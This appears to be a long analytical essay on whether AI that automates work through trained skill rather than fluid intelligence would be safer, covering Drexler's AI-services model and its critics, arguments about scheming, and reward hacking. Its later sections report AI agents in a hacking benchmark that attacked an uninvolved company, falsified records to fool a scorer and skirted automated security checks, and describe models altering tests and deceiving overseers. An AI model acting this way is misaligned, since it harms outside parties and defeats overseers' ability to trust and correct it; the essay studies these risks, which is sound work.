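# Whether automation without fluid intelligence would make the AI transition safer

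## What it means to automate work without fluid intelligence

Automation without fluid intelligence would mean that machines do most paid work by drawing on what they learned in training, while remaining poor at problems unlike any they trained on. AI safety researchers discuss this possibility because much of the older writing on the dangers of AI assumed that a machine able to learn and plan its way through almost any situation would come first, and that automating ordinary jobs would be one of its lesser achievements. If more limited machines take over the jobs first, some of the old reasons for alarm may no longer apply, or may apply only later. Some writers therefore expect the transition to be safer. Others think that limited machines are dangerous enough in the hands of their owners, or that competition will soon lead to more capable replacements.

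### Two kinds of intelligence

The term "fluid intelligence" comes from psychology. In 1943 Raymond Cattell, who wanted better intelligence tests for adults, proposed that adult mental capacity is of two kinds. He described fluid ability as a general power to perceive relations between things, new or old, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of established habits of judgment in a particular field. A person needs fluid ability to form these habits, but no longer needs it to use them. Cattell thought that intelligence tests always measure a mixture of the two, with fluid ability dominant in children and crystallized ability responsible for adults' best performances.

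*Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) examines the letters between Cattell and the psychologist Donald Hebb and concludes that Cattell adopted Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them. Hebb developed the idea from his work on brain injury. In the late 1930s he tested patients in Montreal after surgeons had removed parts of their brains to stop epileptic seizures. Four patients who had lost the left frontal lobe showed no apparent drop in IQ. Another man, who had undergone surgery on the right temporal lobe, seemed well in conversation and scored one and a half standard deviations above the mean on language tests, but he scored below the mean on non-verbal tests such as mazes and block patterns. Hebb came to think that a person may need much less intellectual power to keep producing a superior response than to produce it for the first time. On this view, a skill can survive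 the loss of the ability that was needed to acquire it. The automation scenario goes further, because it involves systems that have many skills but never had much of that ability.

A puzzle from John Horn, Cattell's student and later collaborator, shows how crystallized and fluid intelligence can reach the same answer. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are there? Someone who knows school algebra can let x stand for the number of one-legged patients, write x + ½(100 − x) × 2, and simplify it to 100. A child who has never seen algebra may notice that half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and the other half wear none, so they average one shoe each, just like the one-legged patients.

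The answer alone doesn't show which route the solver took. This matters less with people. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that no one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same capacity to learn many other things. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its makers can give it as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the game (what Chollet calls priors) or by supplying unlimited training data. He therefore treats skill as the output of intelligence, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, relative to the knowledge it started with, the experience it had, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems with similar built-in knowledge get the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance,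 the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

Chollet's formal version distinguishes two things that people often both call "the AI". An "intelligent system" takes in experience and produces a "skill program", a frozen copy of what the system can do at a given task at a given moment. In his example, a training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network it produces is the skill program. On this account, a firm that sells access to a finished network is selling a skill program, and much of the intelligence stays with the training procedure and the engineers who run it. How well "the AI" copes with novelty therefore depends on which parts are counted as the AI. A network that cannot learn anything after training may belong to a firm that retrains it every month, and the firm as a whole may cope with new conditions rather well. A separate word, *adaptable*, is useful for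 a whole system, including its memory and tools, that handles situations its training did not cover.

Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a fair worry that his test, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. This objection applies more to the test than to his definition.

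Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes on AI strategy, has a working definition based on computation rather than learning. Crystallized intelligence is how well a system performs with only a little computation per question, such as one pass through a trained neural network. Fluid intelligence is how much better it performs when it uses its full thinking time, whether to follow a long chain of reasoning or to search through possible moves, as the Go program AlphaGo did. If P(c) is performance with an amount c of computation, crystallized intelligence is P(little) and fluid intelligence is P(full) − P(little).

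An engineer can measure Cotton-Barratt's subtraction, which is a real advantage, but it doesn't always agree with Chollet's ratio. Suppose a model has practised on millions of mathematics problems and gains a lot from an hour's thought about one more of the same sort. Its fluid intelligence is high by the subtraction but fairly low by the ratio, because the skill took so much practice to acquire. Oddly, teaching a system the answers beforehand also lowers its fluid intelligence by the subtraction, since thinking has nothing left to add. Chollet's definition fits the safety debate better, because that debate depends mostly on how a system handles the unfamiliar. In what follows, fluid intelligence means the ability to work out unfamiliar problems and to pick up new skills from little experience. Crystallized intelligence means performance that comes from stored knowledge and trained skill,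 with little fresh thinking.

Crystallized intelligence can be more than repeating memorized answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies psychologists' distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence to a network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2). The network had learned a general algorithm from particular sums, and the paper calls this understanding. But the algorithm was fixed during training and does not adapt to new challenges afterwards. A crystallized system can therefore be right for good reasons, but only on problems where those reasons hold.

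Knowledge and reasoning do not separate neatly in test results. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared many models across many benchmarks and found that a single number per model predicted the scores very well. In a further analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that the first statistical component accounted for about half of all the variance. Models that know more also seem to tend to reason better, so the two abilities are probably not independent. But these analyses compare models with one another, so they are less informative about how far models fall short of people in each ability. Every model could improve at both recall and reasoning year after year and still be much further below people in reasoning than in recall.

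### Fluid intelligence is not agency

In this debate, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. The definitions above don't require a system to be an agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that Chollet's definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals. It is easy to picture a system with both fluid intelligence and agency, only one of them, or neither.

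A translation service does not have much of either. It takes in one text, returns another, and stops. It translates well because it has been trained on a great deal of text in the languages involved, and it would translate less well from a language for which it had only a short grammar and a word list. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) uses translation as his example of a service that could become superintelligent and still be safe.

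An automated trading program has agency but little else. It places thousands of orders in pursuit of profit, choosing each one without human approval, and it may keep trading at full speed after the market has changed in a way its designers did not anticipate.

A system can also have a great deal of fluid intelligence without automating work. For example, a question-answering system might solve kinds of problems nobody has posed before, such as a fault in a machine of entirely new design, but do nothing between questions and leave the repair to someone else.

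A general agent combines the two. If it were put in charge of a company, it would work towards its goal for months, choosing its own steps and learning whatever the job turned out to require.

Both sides often apply arguments about one of these properties to the other. A common argument for the safety of AI services is that each delivers a bounded result and then stops. This argument is about agency, and it doesn't show that automation without fluid intelligence would be safe, because such automation could consist largely of programs like the trader, which never stop. Another argument is that a system poor at unfamiliar problems would struggle to deceive its overseers. This one is about fluidity, so it gives no reason to prefer services to agents as such. It also doesn't apply to the brilliant question-answerer, which a person with bad intentions could put to considerable use. Critics make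 the same mistake when they show that businesses want agents and conclude that businesses will soon have fluid ones.

The two properties are easy to confuse because each helps the other. A long task in open surroundings keeps presenting situations that the agent wasn't trained for, so an agent without much fluid intelligence tends to fail more often the longer it works alone. This matters less in a stock exchange's order book, which is far more regular than a hospital ward.

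### The scenario

With these terms in hand the scenario is short. Trained skill automates most work before general agents arrive.

"Most work" means most of the tasks that people now do for pay. Some of the remaining work will be handling the cases that an automated system cannot. "Trained skill" means that the systems do the work mainly without fluid intelligence, though they may have some. Some of them may well be agents. "Before" specifies the order of events, but not the date or the length of the interval between them. An interval of six months would satisfy the definition but would be of little use for preparing for what comes next.

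A person has only one lifetime in which to study, so people who master a great deal are almost always fairly quick learners. AI systems can become competent without learning quickly, because they can train on more material than any human could read and retain far more of it. Drexler argues that learning and competence are separable in practice as well as in principle, and that they are related in a radically different way in AI than in humans. If so, developers could automate work without fluid intelligence by collecting data or building simulations for one trade after another, starting with those where a computer can easily check the results, such as programming. This would be laborious, because each new trade would need its own round of training, and any quick learning would happen in the laboratories.

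Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, is similar to this scenario but not identical. In his model, many services together do what people expected a general agent to do. Some of these services develop new ones, and agents are one class of product among others. Such a collection might be highly adaptable as a whole even if no single service were.

### Safer in what sense

The debate concerns four kinds of harm. In a loss of control, AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer stop or correct them. In a seizure of power, a person or small group uses obedient AI to take over a state or an economy without needing the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, and it can happen without anyone intending harm.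 Accidents happen when systems that perform well in familiar conditions fail badly in unfamiliar ones, perhaps in many places at once.

Weak fluid intelligence helps most directly against loss of control. It helps much less against a coup, which requires only that the machines work and obey, and it may make accidents more likely. Drexler is as optimistic about AI services as anyone in this literature, yet he titles one chapter "The AI-services model brings ample risks". The risks he lists include help for bad actors, disruptive and addictive applications, and the possibility that services will make dangerous agents easier to build.

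"Safer" also needs a comparison, and people use the word with at least three in mind. The first is between two worlds in the same year, one where trained skill does most of the work and one where general agents do. The second looks only at how much danger people face while trained skill does most of the work. Services could be less dangerous than general agents but still dangerous enough to bring down a government, so a world could do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. The third covers the whole transition, including whatever follows when general agents arrive.

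The last comparison can give a different answer from the others. Let d be the chance of a lasting catastrophe if general agents arrive directly. Let p be the chance of one during the period of trained skill, and q the chance of one afterwards if the period passes without one. Going through this period first makes the whole transition safer only if (1 − p)(1 − q) is greater than 1 − d. Suppose d is 20 percent and p is 5 percent. The period itself is then much less dangerous than the direct arrival of general agents, but going through it makes the transition safer only if q is below about 16 percent. If the period merely delayed general agents and their risk stayed at 20 percent, the overall risk would rise to 24 percent.

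The outcome then depends on how the period changes q. Better methods for controlling AI would lower q, as would institutions that had learned to govern AI while the stakes were smaller. q would rise if people had meanwhile lost the skills and bargaining power they might have used to resist. It would also rise if the period built up an overhang, a stock of computing power, data and tools that a new kind of AI could use at once, so that general agents arrived suddenly.

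## The case that bounded AI services are safer than general agents

People who expect little danger from a period of trained skill often imagine a very capable system that does only the job it is given. Holden Karnofsky (2012) gave an early version of this idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing a small research charity that expected advanced AI to be an agent maximizing some goal, and wanted to work out a goal safe enough to give it. He thought such an agent would very probably turn out badly even if a hundred experts had checked the goal, and he asked why anyone should build an agent at all.

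Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. For Karnofsky, the difference between such a tool and an agent is one instruction. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool reports A to a person, along with its likely consequences and other actions that also score well. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, because its instructions don't reward it for getting its advice accepted.

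This is convincing for driving directions, which a driver can check against the road. One reader replied under the post that it is less convincing for a long plan about something important, because people might follow the plan without understanding the reason for each step. Tool AI also can't automate much work by itself, such as sorting a firm's parcels, because it leaves every action to people.

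### Services in place of a general agent

Like Karnofsky, Drexler is suspicious of agents, but his comprehensive AI services (CAIS) are allowed to act. In a summary with the same title as Drexler's report, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and bounded time. Driving a passenger across town can count as a service.

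Drexler was arguing against a picture then common in AI safety, in which a single machine rewrites itself until it far surpasses people, while pursuing some goal in the world. He calls this machine an AGI agent. This description is narrower than "general agent", because an agent can adapt to most kinds of task without rewriting itself.

His case begins with the separation of learning from competence, which is routine in AI engineering. A released system can stay fixed while the learning happens elsewhere. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars can send millions of miles of driving experience a day to a development centre, which trains a new version, tests it and sends it out. The cars don't change between updates. This helps with safety because the system on the road is the one the engineers tested, whereas a system that kept learning after its release could drift into behaviour nobody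 had examined.

In the older picture, AI improves because a machine rewrites itself. In Drexler's account, the improvement comes from research and development as a whole. Making better AI involves many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for better network designs, and none of them requires universal competence. If AI can eventually do any human task, it can do these too. By 2017 researchers had automated some of the search for network designs, although people still had to define what the search would cover. As machines take over more of the work, better components help to produce still better components. Progress could then become extremely fast without any one system improving itself.

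Drexler also thinks a self-improving agent would be harder to build than bounded AI services, because putting a complicated process inside a single agent doesn't simplify it. And a machine on its way to becoming dangerous would have to be good at AI development before it was good at seizing power. Its owners could use the earlier versions for ordinary research, and would then have little reason to put the whole process inside one opaque system.

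Drexler argues that a collection of AI services can extend itself to tasks that no existing service covers, because developing a new service is itself a task that services can perform. Suppose a port wants software to inspect a type of container it has never handled before. One service discusses the requirements with the port's officials. Others propose a design, train the components, try to make the result fail, and monitor it once it is in use. The finished inspection service contains none of the systems that built it. On this view, general intelligence is the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and it belongs to the whole pool of services rather than to any one of them. Drexler intends the "comprehensive" in CAIS to be as broad as the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

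This leads to his most contested claim, that general agents offer no compelling value. Buyers want specific tasks done, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and no single task requires every competence. If the pool of services can supply whatever people ask for, a self-modifying agent adds danger but little value.

I think this is a good argument against the agent that Drexler describes. It is much weaker against an agent that doesn't modify its own code but can handle whatever comes up during a long task. He doesn't really oppose building such agents, and expects the pool to include "adaptive, upgradable, task-oriented agents". So he may count some systems that other writers would call general agents as services, as long as their tasks have limits.

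### Broad knowledge and a narrow task

Drexler's translation example is meant to show that a system can know a great deal about the world without aiming to change it. To translate a geology paper well, a translator has to know whether "fault" means a fracture in rock or a mistake. Drexler lists psychology, philosophy, history, geophysics, chemistry and engineering among the subjects that would help, and a superintelligent translator might know more about all of them than anyone alive.

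The task stays small all the same, since each episode ends with one finished text. Drexler wants developers to optimize the system for both quality and efficiency, and although he gives no formula, a simple one shows how this would work. Let Q(x, y) be the quality of output y as a translation of text x, let C be the computation used, and let λ be the price that the developers put on computation. Training then favours systems with a high score on

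Q(x, y) − λC.

Knowing about volcanoes raises Q when the text is about volcanoes. Planning how to get more servers next month raises C but not Q, because the score covers only the current text. So training pushes the system towards using its knowledge to choose words and away from working on other projects.

Drexler draws support from an idea that people usually cite as a warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible one. If that is right, it could also have a very modest one. Safety researchers worry that agents with all sorts of aims would try to stay switched on and gather resources. Both are useful for almost any project that reaches far into the future, but neither is much use for a short task such as translating a page.

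All of this depends on how the developers score the system, and a firm could choose a different score. If it rewarded the translator for bringing customers back next month, influencing those customers would raise the score. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included keeping people in conversation for as long as possible. Conversation isn't obviously a bigger task than translation, but that objective rewards influencing people's behavior in a way that Q does not. A network might also acquire some wider aim that the score doesn't reward. If that aim used little computation and didn't make the translations worse, training on the score would not remove it.

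### Where the safety would come from

Drexler argues that powerful optimization for a bounded task makes a system less dangerous, though safety researchers have often treated such optimization as a danger in itself. Optimizing for one task tends to sacrifice other abilities, as when a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Off-task abilities use resources, so an optimizer that takes resource use into account will remove them. In Drexler's view, the components of a well-optimized development system would have no spare time to plan anything unrelated to their tasks, such as world domination.

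Developers can also limit what goes into a system even when they can't read what happens inside it. A network can't use information that it never received and can't infer. For example, it couldn't reconstruct an encyclopedia article from physics alone. Developers can also wipe a system's memory between jobs. During training, they can supply an ability as an outside service, so that the network doesn't need to develop its own version and every use of the ability is visible. A system that plans food production would be expected to call on services for cooking and delivery, but someone should investigate if it calls on one for synthesizing neurotoxins.

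In a collection of AI services, one can propose a design while rivals, with different training and no memory of earlier rounds, look for faults in it. A fixed program can't negotiate with its critics or adapt its behaviour to their goals. A client who distrusts one service can consult another, which would be pointless if both were parts of a single agent. This is much of the reason Drexler refuses to treat a system of services as one large agent with a single goal.

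People also choose what the services are for. Drexler doesn't think this slows progress, because a product that ignores its buyer's wishes is a bad product. Basic research could run quickly with little supervision, since a better algorithm has no effect until someone builds it into an application. In applications, models trained to predict human approval could warn of plans that people would object to. He also expects people to keep making strategic decisions themselves, since these usually leave time to weigh advice, though competition may make this harder.

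None of these protections is automatic. A firm can leave a system's memory on, buy its critic from the same supplier as its designer, or stop reading the warnings. Drexler presents CAIS partly as a description of how AI development already works and partly as a recommendation, and the safety case depends heavily on developers following the recommendation. He shows that very capable AI needn't be an uncontrollable agent, which was a useful contribution in 2019, but he leaves open whether developers will take these precautions.

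### The risks Drexler concedes

Drexler acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks people will probably use the services to build a dangerous agent unless someone actively prevents it. Services with strict limits might also interact so that together they behave like an agent, a problem he leaves for further study. Even a service that has no use for power, such as a translator, may be employed by a company or army that seeks it. Drexler expects human organizations to pursue survival and expansion as intensely as ever, with much better tools. Commercial success doesn't guarantee safety either, since there would be enormous scope for systems that please the people they harm.

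Drexler's answer to the threat of a dangerous agent is largely that powerful services will come first, and defenders will use them to prepare. Wei Dai, who has written on AI safety for many years, questioned this in a long exchange under Shah's summary. If services can build almost anything, someone could assemble an agent from them about as soon as they became good enough to defend against one, so Dai asked where the time to prepare would come from. Shah suggested that existing methods train systems over limited periods, and that nobody quite knew how to train one to plan over very long periods. But he agreed that Drexler's arguments on this point weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

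Services that did not delay general agents might still be much safer while they lasted, but they would do little to reduce q, the chance of a catastrophe after general agents arrive.

Dai raised another difficulty, which I find harder to answer. Suppose someone asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service delivers its plan within the time allowed and stops, but the plan itself might still involve deceiving the people who might object to it, or something worse. Shah accepted that the dangerous subgoals could reappear "one level up", in the plan rather than the planner. He thought they would be easier to deal with there, though he couldn't fully say why. One reason might be that people can read a plan before they carry it out, but that helps only if they understand it. Taking Google Maps as a model for advice about everything had the same problem.

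### Can the services be kept separate?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo criticized the model but accepted parts of it. He was sympathetic to the claim that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system outperforms people at nearly everything. He suggested that deep learning might keep succeeding wherever data is plentiful without ever learning to reason in general ways. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, yet not understand the law as they do. This is very close to the scenario of automation by trained skill. Ngo also thought that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent.

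Ngo objected that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gave writing his own comments on CAIS as an example of a task that is hard to divide. As he wrote, he drew on a general impression of Drexler's ideas, formed over months of reading and conversation, and kept revising it. It is hard to see which service would hold that impression, or how it would pass it to a separate essay-writing service. Training might divide the work successfully if it were free to shape the parts and their connections, but people might then be unable to tell what each part did. Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of their tasks, so building those faculties once should take fewer resources than building them again for every service.

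Shah reached a similar view from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had outperformed systems that engineers had divided into stages. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power, but he thought a single system would later do better at most tasks.

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's 2019 report, and developments since then have largely favored his critics on this question. Drexler had envisioned a specialized system for each kind of service. Developers instead trained large models on text of every kind, and a single model could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. Drexler had written that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but a language model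 that translates well can at least attempt to plan one. Optimization did not strip away off-task abilities, because much the same training served many tasks at once. This undermines the comparison with racing cars and buses. It also makes it harder to rely on keeping information out of a system, because such broad training leaves out very few subjects.

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reconsidered his report and wrote that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that putting many abilities into one system would be needlessly complex. He now thought general agents could be developed more directly than he had expected, and he considered their development likely even though services had made them less valuable. He also found it "far from reassuring" that a model able to play many human characters could play a dangerous agent just as readily. He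 expected the main threat to come from people acting irresponsibly, maliciously or in pursuit of power.

He still thought that the abstract model fitted the facts quite well, and I think he was right that broad knowledge and narrow tasks can coexist, as he had predicted with the translation example. The new systems had acquired broad knowledge of the world mainly by predicting text, with little or no practice at acting in it. In 2019 he had taken seriously the possibility that general competence would need human-like exploration of the world, which he thought brought its own risks. Developers could also focus a general model on a task through further training or just instructions. A language model asked to translate a chemistry paper uses a lot of chemistry knowledge to do so and then stops. But the boundary is no longer where he had put it. It now depends much more on the training and instructions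 that direct a model to a task than on what the model can do.

A boundary of that kind is easier to move, and it affects how well the other protections work. If a designer and its critic are the same model with different instructions, they are likely to share some blind spots. Drexler replies that developers can diversify models through training and prompting, and needn't give them persistent memory or let them communicate. That is true, but developers must now deliberately create the independence that his earlier model got from having many separately built systems.

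### When a service keeps working

Shah also disagreed about the safety of fixed software. He pointed out that a trained system can go on planning after its training ends if it has access to external memory. This fits language models fairly well. If a model has tools and can save notes, what it writes one day can change what it does the next, even though nobody has altered the network. Engineers may have tested the network thoroughly but never with the notes it accumulates over weeks of use.

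Ngo was most doubtful about the overseer that would combine the other services to carry out complex plans. It would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to keep working until the plans were complete, which makes it very different from a translator. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case they disagree about how well a divided overseer could compete. There would also be pressure to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of one AI system or the work of another, the firm may see no reason to keep one, and may give the combined system an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

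In 2023 Drexler wrote that, so far, we seemed to be in an AI-services world. Developers have since turned the same sort of model into agents that use tools over long stretches of work, and it is less clear what to call these. A programming agent with a set job, a budget and a deadline is still a service, but it stops being one if a company puts it in charge of its computer systems indefinitely, though the model may be identical. Ngo had worried that CAIS replaced a fuzzy notion of general AI with an equally fuzzy notion of a service. The definition seems clear enough to me, but it applies to jobs rather than machines, so a system can stop being a service without any change to its design.

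### Services that learn

CAIS only partly supports the scenario of automation without fluid intelligence. Drexler treats the ability to learn as one more capability that a service can provide. He allows for services with general, human-like learning abilities, as long as people apply them to bounded tasks. A CAIS world could therefore contain a great deal of fluid intelligence.

His safety argument doesn't require fluid intelligence to be scarce, either. The superintelligent translator is safe because its task is limited, and it would be just as safe if it could learn an unknown language from a few pages.

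Weak fluid intelligence may even remove some of CAIS's appeal. The pool of services is general because it can develop a service for any task that comes up, and some of those tasks will be new. Dai challenged Shah with the example of a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past examples to train on, and they may be poor guides to the next case. A narrow system could easily miss the consequences that matter most. A general reasoner might catch them, but Dai thought that by the time anyone had one, AI would already have produced many other risky technologies, and the reasoner could replace many of the narrow services. Shah had no detailed account of how to build the prediction service and was relying on the general trend of AI handling increasingly complex tasks.

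Dai feared that crucial protective services would appear late, after many simpler services that are hard to keep from people who would misuse them. If machines remain poor at unfamiliar problems, the protective services could take a long time to appear, and people would have to do that work themselves until then.

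## The case that weak general reasoning makes dangerous scheming harder

AI systems that are poor at unfamiliar problems leave more protective work to people, but they may also be easier to supervise. An AI system is scheming when it covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Doing this well seems to require a lot of fluid intelligence, so a company might have systems that write excellent software but couldn't deceive it for long.

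An accounting system that aimed to move money to an account only it controlled would have to recognize that its owners would object, guess what they check, and keep its explanations consistent when someone asked an unexpected question. It couldn't practise most of this beforehand, because every firm's checks are different and the auditors can change them. A system with vast knowledge of accounting but weak general reasoning would probably make mistakes, and one mistake could expose it.

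People overseeing an AI with weak general reasoning have an easier job. They can test it regularly, look inside the network for signs of deception, use specialized AI systems to review its work, and tighten the security around it. A schemer would have to get past all of these, and even deliberately failing a test to look less capable takes some thought. Language models do much of their longer thinking in written text that developers can read, so a complicated plan is likely to leave traces there.

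Even a modest weakness in handling unfamiliar steps could make a long covert plan much less likely to stay hidden. Suppose a plan has k such steps, and the system gets through each one unnoticed with probability r. If the steps are independent, the whole plan stays hidden with probability rᵏ. For a plan of 20 steps, that is about 82 percent when r is 0.99 but only 12 percent when r is 0.9. Running many copies of the system reduces this protection. If ten copies each made an independent attempt with a 12 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 73 percent of the time, unless an early failure led someone to stop the rest.

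A writer who made this argument in 2026 called weak fluid intelligence great news for safety while it lasts. The writer gave a probability of about 20 percent that AI's dependence on training data will seriously slow progress, compared with forecasts such as the median timelines of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That is not the probability that scheming requires good general reasoning, which the writer said only might be true. Someone could be sure that weak reasoning prevents scheming and still expect the protection to be brief. Safety methods developed in the meantime may also fail on the next kind of AI.

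The argument assumes that scheming requires fresh reasoning, that a model can't learn scheming as a skill in training, and that overseers remain more capable than the systems they watch.

### Harm without much stealth

Google DeepMind made a similar assumption about stealth in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It assumed that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and tests on substitute tasks suggested that it fell short.

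Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), rejects the claim that severe harm has to involve stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. In both cases the code went out through a trusted route and the ordinary controls failed, without anyone having to hide anything.

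Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents. They show how much damage one bad change can do, but a saboteur would still have to get the change accepted.

They do undermine the idea that a dangerous deception must be long. If a single accepted change is enough, k is 1, and a system with an r of 0.9 succeeds nine times out of ten. Weak reasoning protects much better against a scheme that has to last for months than against one bad act by a system that people already trust with important software.

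### Deception as a trained skill

A model might also learn to deceive the way it learns to program, since human writing is full of fraud, espionage and office politics. Language models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, fairly well without special training in it. This could be a sign of fluid intelligence or the result of having read so much about people negotiating and betraying one another, and neither explanation would reassure an overseer.

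Practice may matter more than reading. Suppose a model attempts thousands of tasks under the same kind of check and sometimes earns more reward by getting around it. Training strengthens whatever the model did on those occasions, though nobody intended this. Afterwards the model can repeat the behavior without working out anything new.

Deception learned this way should work against checks like those in training but fail against different ones, which gives an overseer a good reason to vary them. But AI companies train their models especially heavily in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and a model doing that work inside a company may have access to the company's own systems. Models may therefore have had the most practice in the work where scheming would do the most damage.

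### Gaming a score

Weak general reasoning offers little protection against reward hacking, a kind of harmful conduct that requires no hidden plan. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its developers didn't want, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the program. If this works during training, it can become a habit, which the system can repeat without having to work it out each time.

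Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure whether a model's failures follow a pattern of this sort. When a model attempts the same task many times, part of its error comes from bias, meaning that it tends to go wrong in the same direction, and part comes from variance, meaning that its results differ from run to run. If B and V are these two parts, the measure is

error-incoherence = V / (B + V).

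Incoherence scores range from near 0 for a model that always cheats in the same way to near 1 for a model whose failures follow no consistent pattern. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments but not in others, so Hägele and colleagues doubt that size alone will remove incoherence. They expect AI systems to cause occasional industrial accidents through unpredictable behavior, and think AI systems are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

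This somewhat supports the view that long schemes would fail, although incoherence is not the same as weak fluid intelligence. A habit can be entirely crystallized and still be very consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. Hundreds of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the task. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents. Two METR staff members and one from the safety organization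 Redwood Research worked on it at OpenAI's offices for six days.

The trouble seems to have begun with impossible tasks. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into in the required way. Agents given such targets started looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

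METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In 97 cases, their reasons for joining included getting access to the program that would score them or information about it. In 89 they included finding solutions or records of other attempts, and in 21 they included helping other agents. AI agents categorized the reasons and the investigators had no time to check the results closely, so the numbers may be off.

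Much of the effort was unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the required answer for any task. They didn't rely on it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting those answers.

The agents were surprisingly well organized in pursuing this mistake. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that an experiment could help the rest. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only a handful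 that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Whether this was scheming depends on whom the agents were trying to deceive. They worked hard to falsify their records to fool the automated scorer, and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and that reasoning was weak. Their behavior fits a learned habit of gaming scores better than a secret plan against OpenAI. But the habit led to days of planning by hundreds of agents, so reward hacking does not always stay simple.

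### Were the agents fluid?

The agents seem to have worked out an unfamiliar problem. They found a way to communicate through an ordinary software store, divided up the work, and achieved things that METR thinks even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

What the agents did may have been less new to them than it looks. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May, and one said that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The number of agents also helped. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, some with budgets for several days of work, so one agent's discovery could quickly spread to hundreds of others. The agents were also very confident in some poor theories. When their computing environments began to reset without warning, several predicted the next reset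 from very little data and got it wrong, though people make this kind of mistake too.

To tell trained skill from fresh reasoning, investigators would need to know what the agents had practised. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, and the investigators couldn't try new problems on the model responsible for about 95 percent of the agents involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it. According to The Decoder, a full inquiry into root causes would examine whether particular runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) had strengthened the behavior, and whether it had appeared suddenly. General tests of adaptability can't be used to establish either of these things.

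Either answer is a problem for the argument from weak reasoning. If the agents relied mostly on trained skill, their lack of fluid intelligence did not prevent a coordinated attack on an outside company. If they were reasoning well about something new, weak reasoning was already becoming less of a protection by the middle of 2026. The agents hardly tried to hide from people and left an enormous written record, which still gives the argument some support. They might have been bad at hiding, but because they hardly tried, their behavior is little evidence of how well they could have done it.

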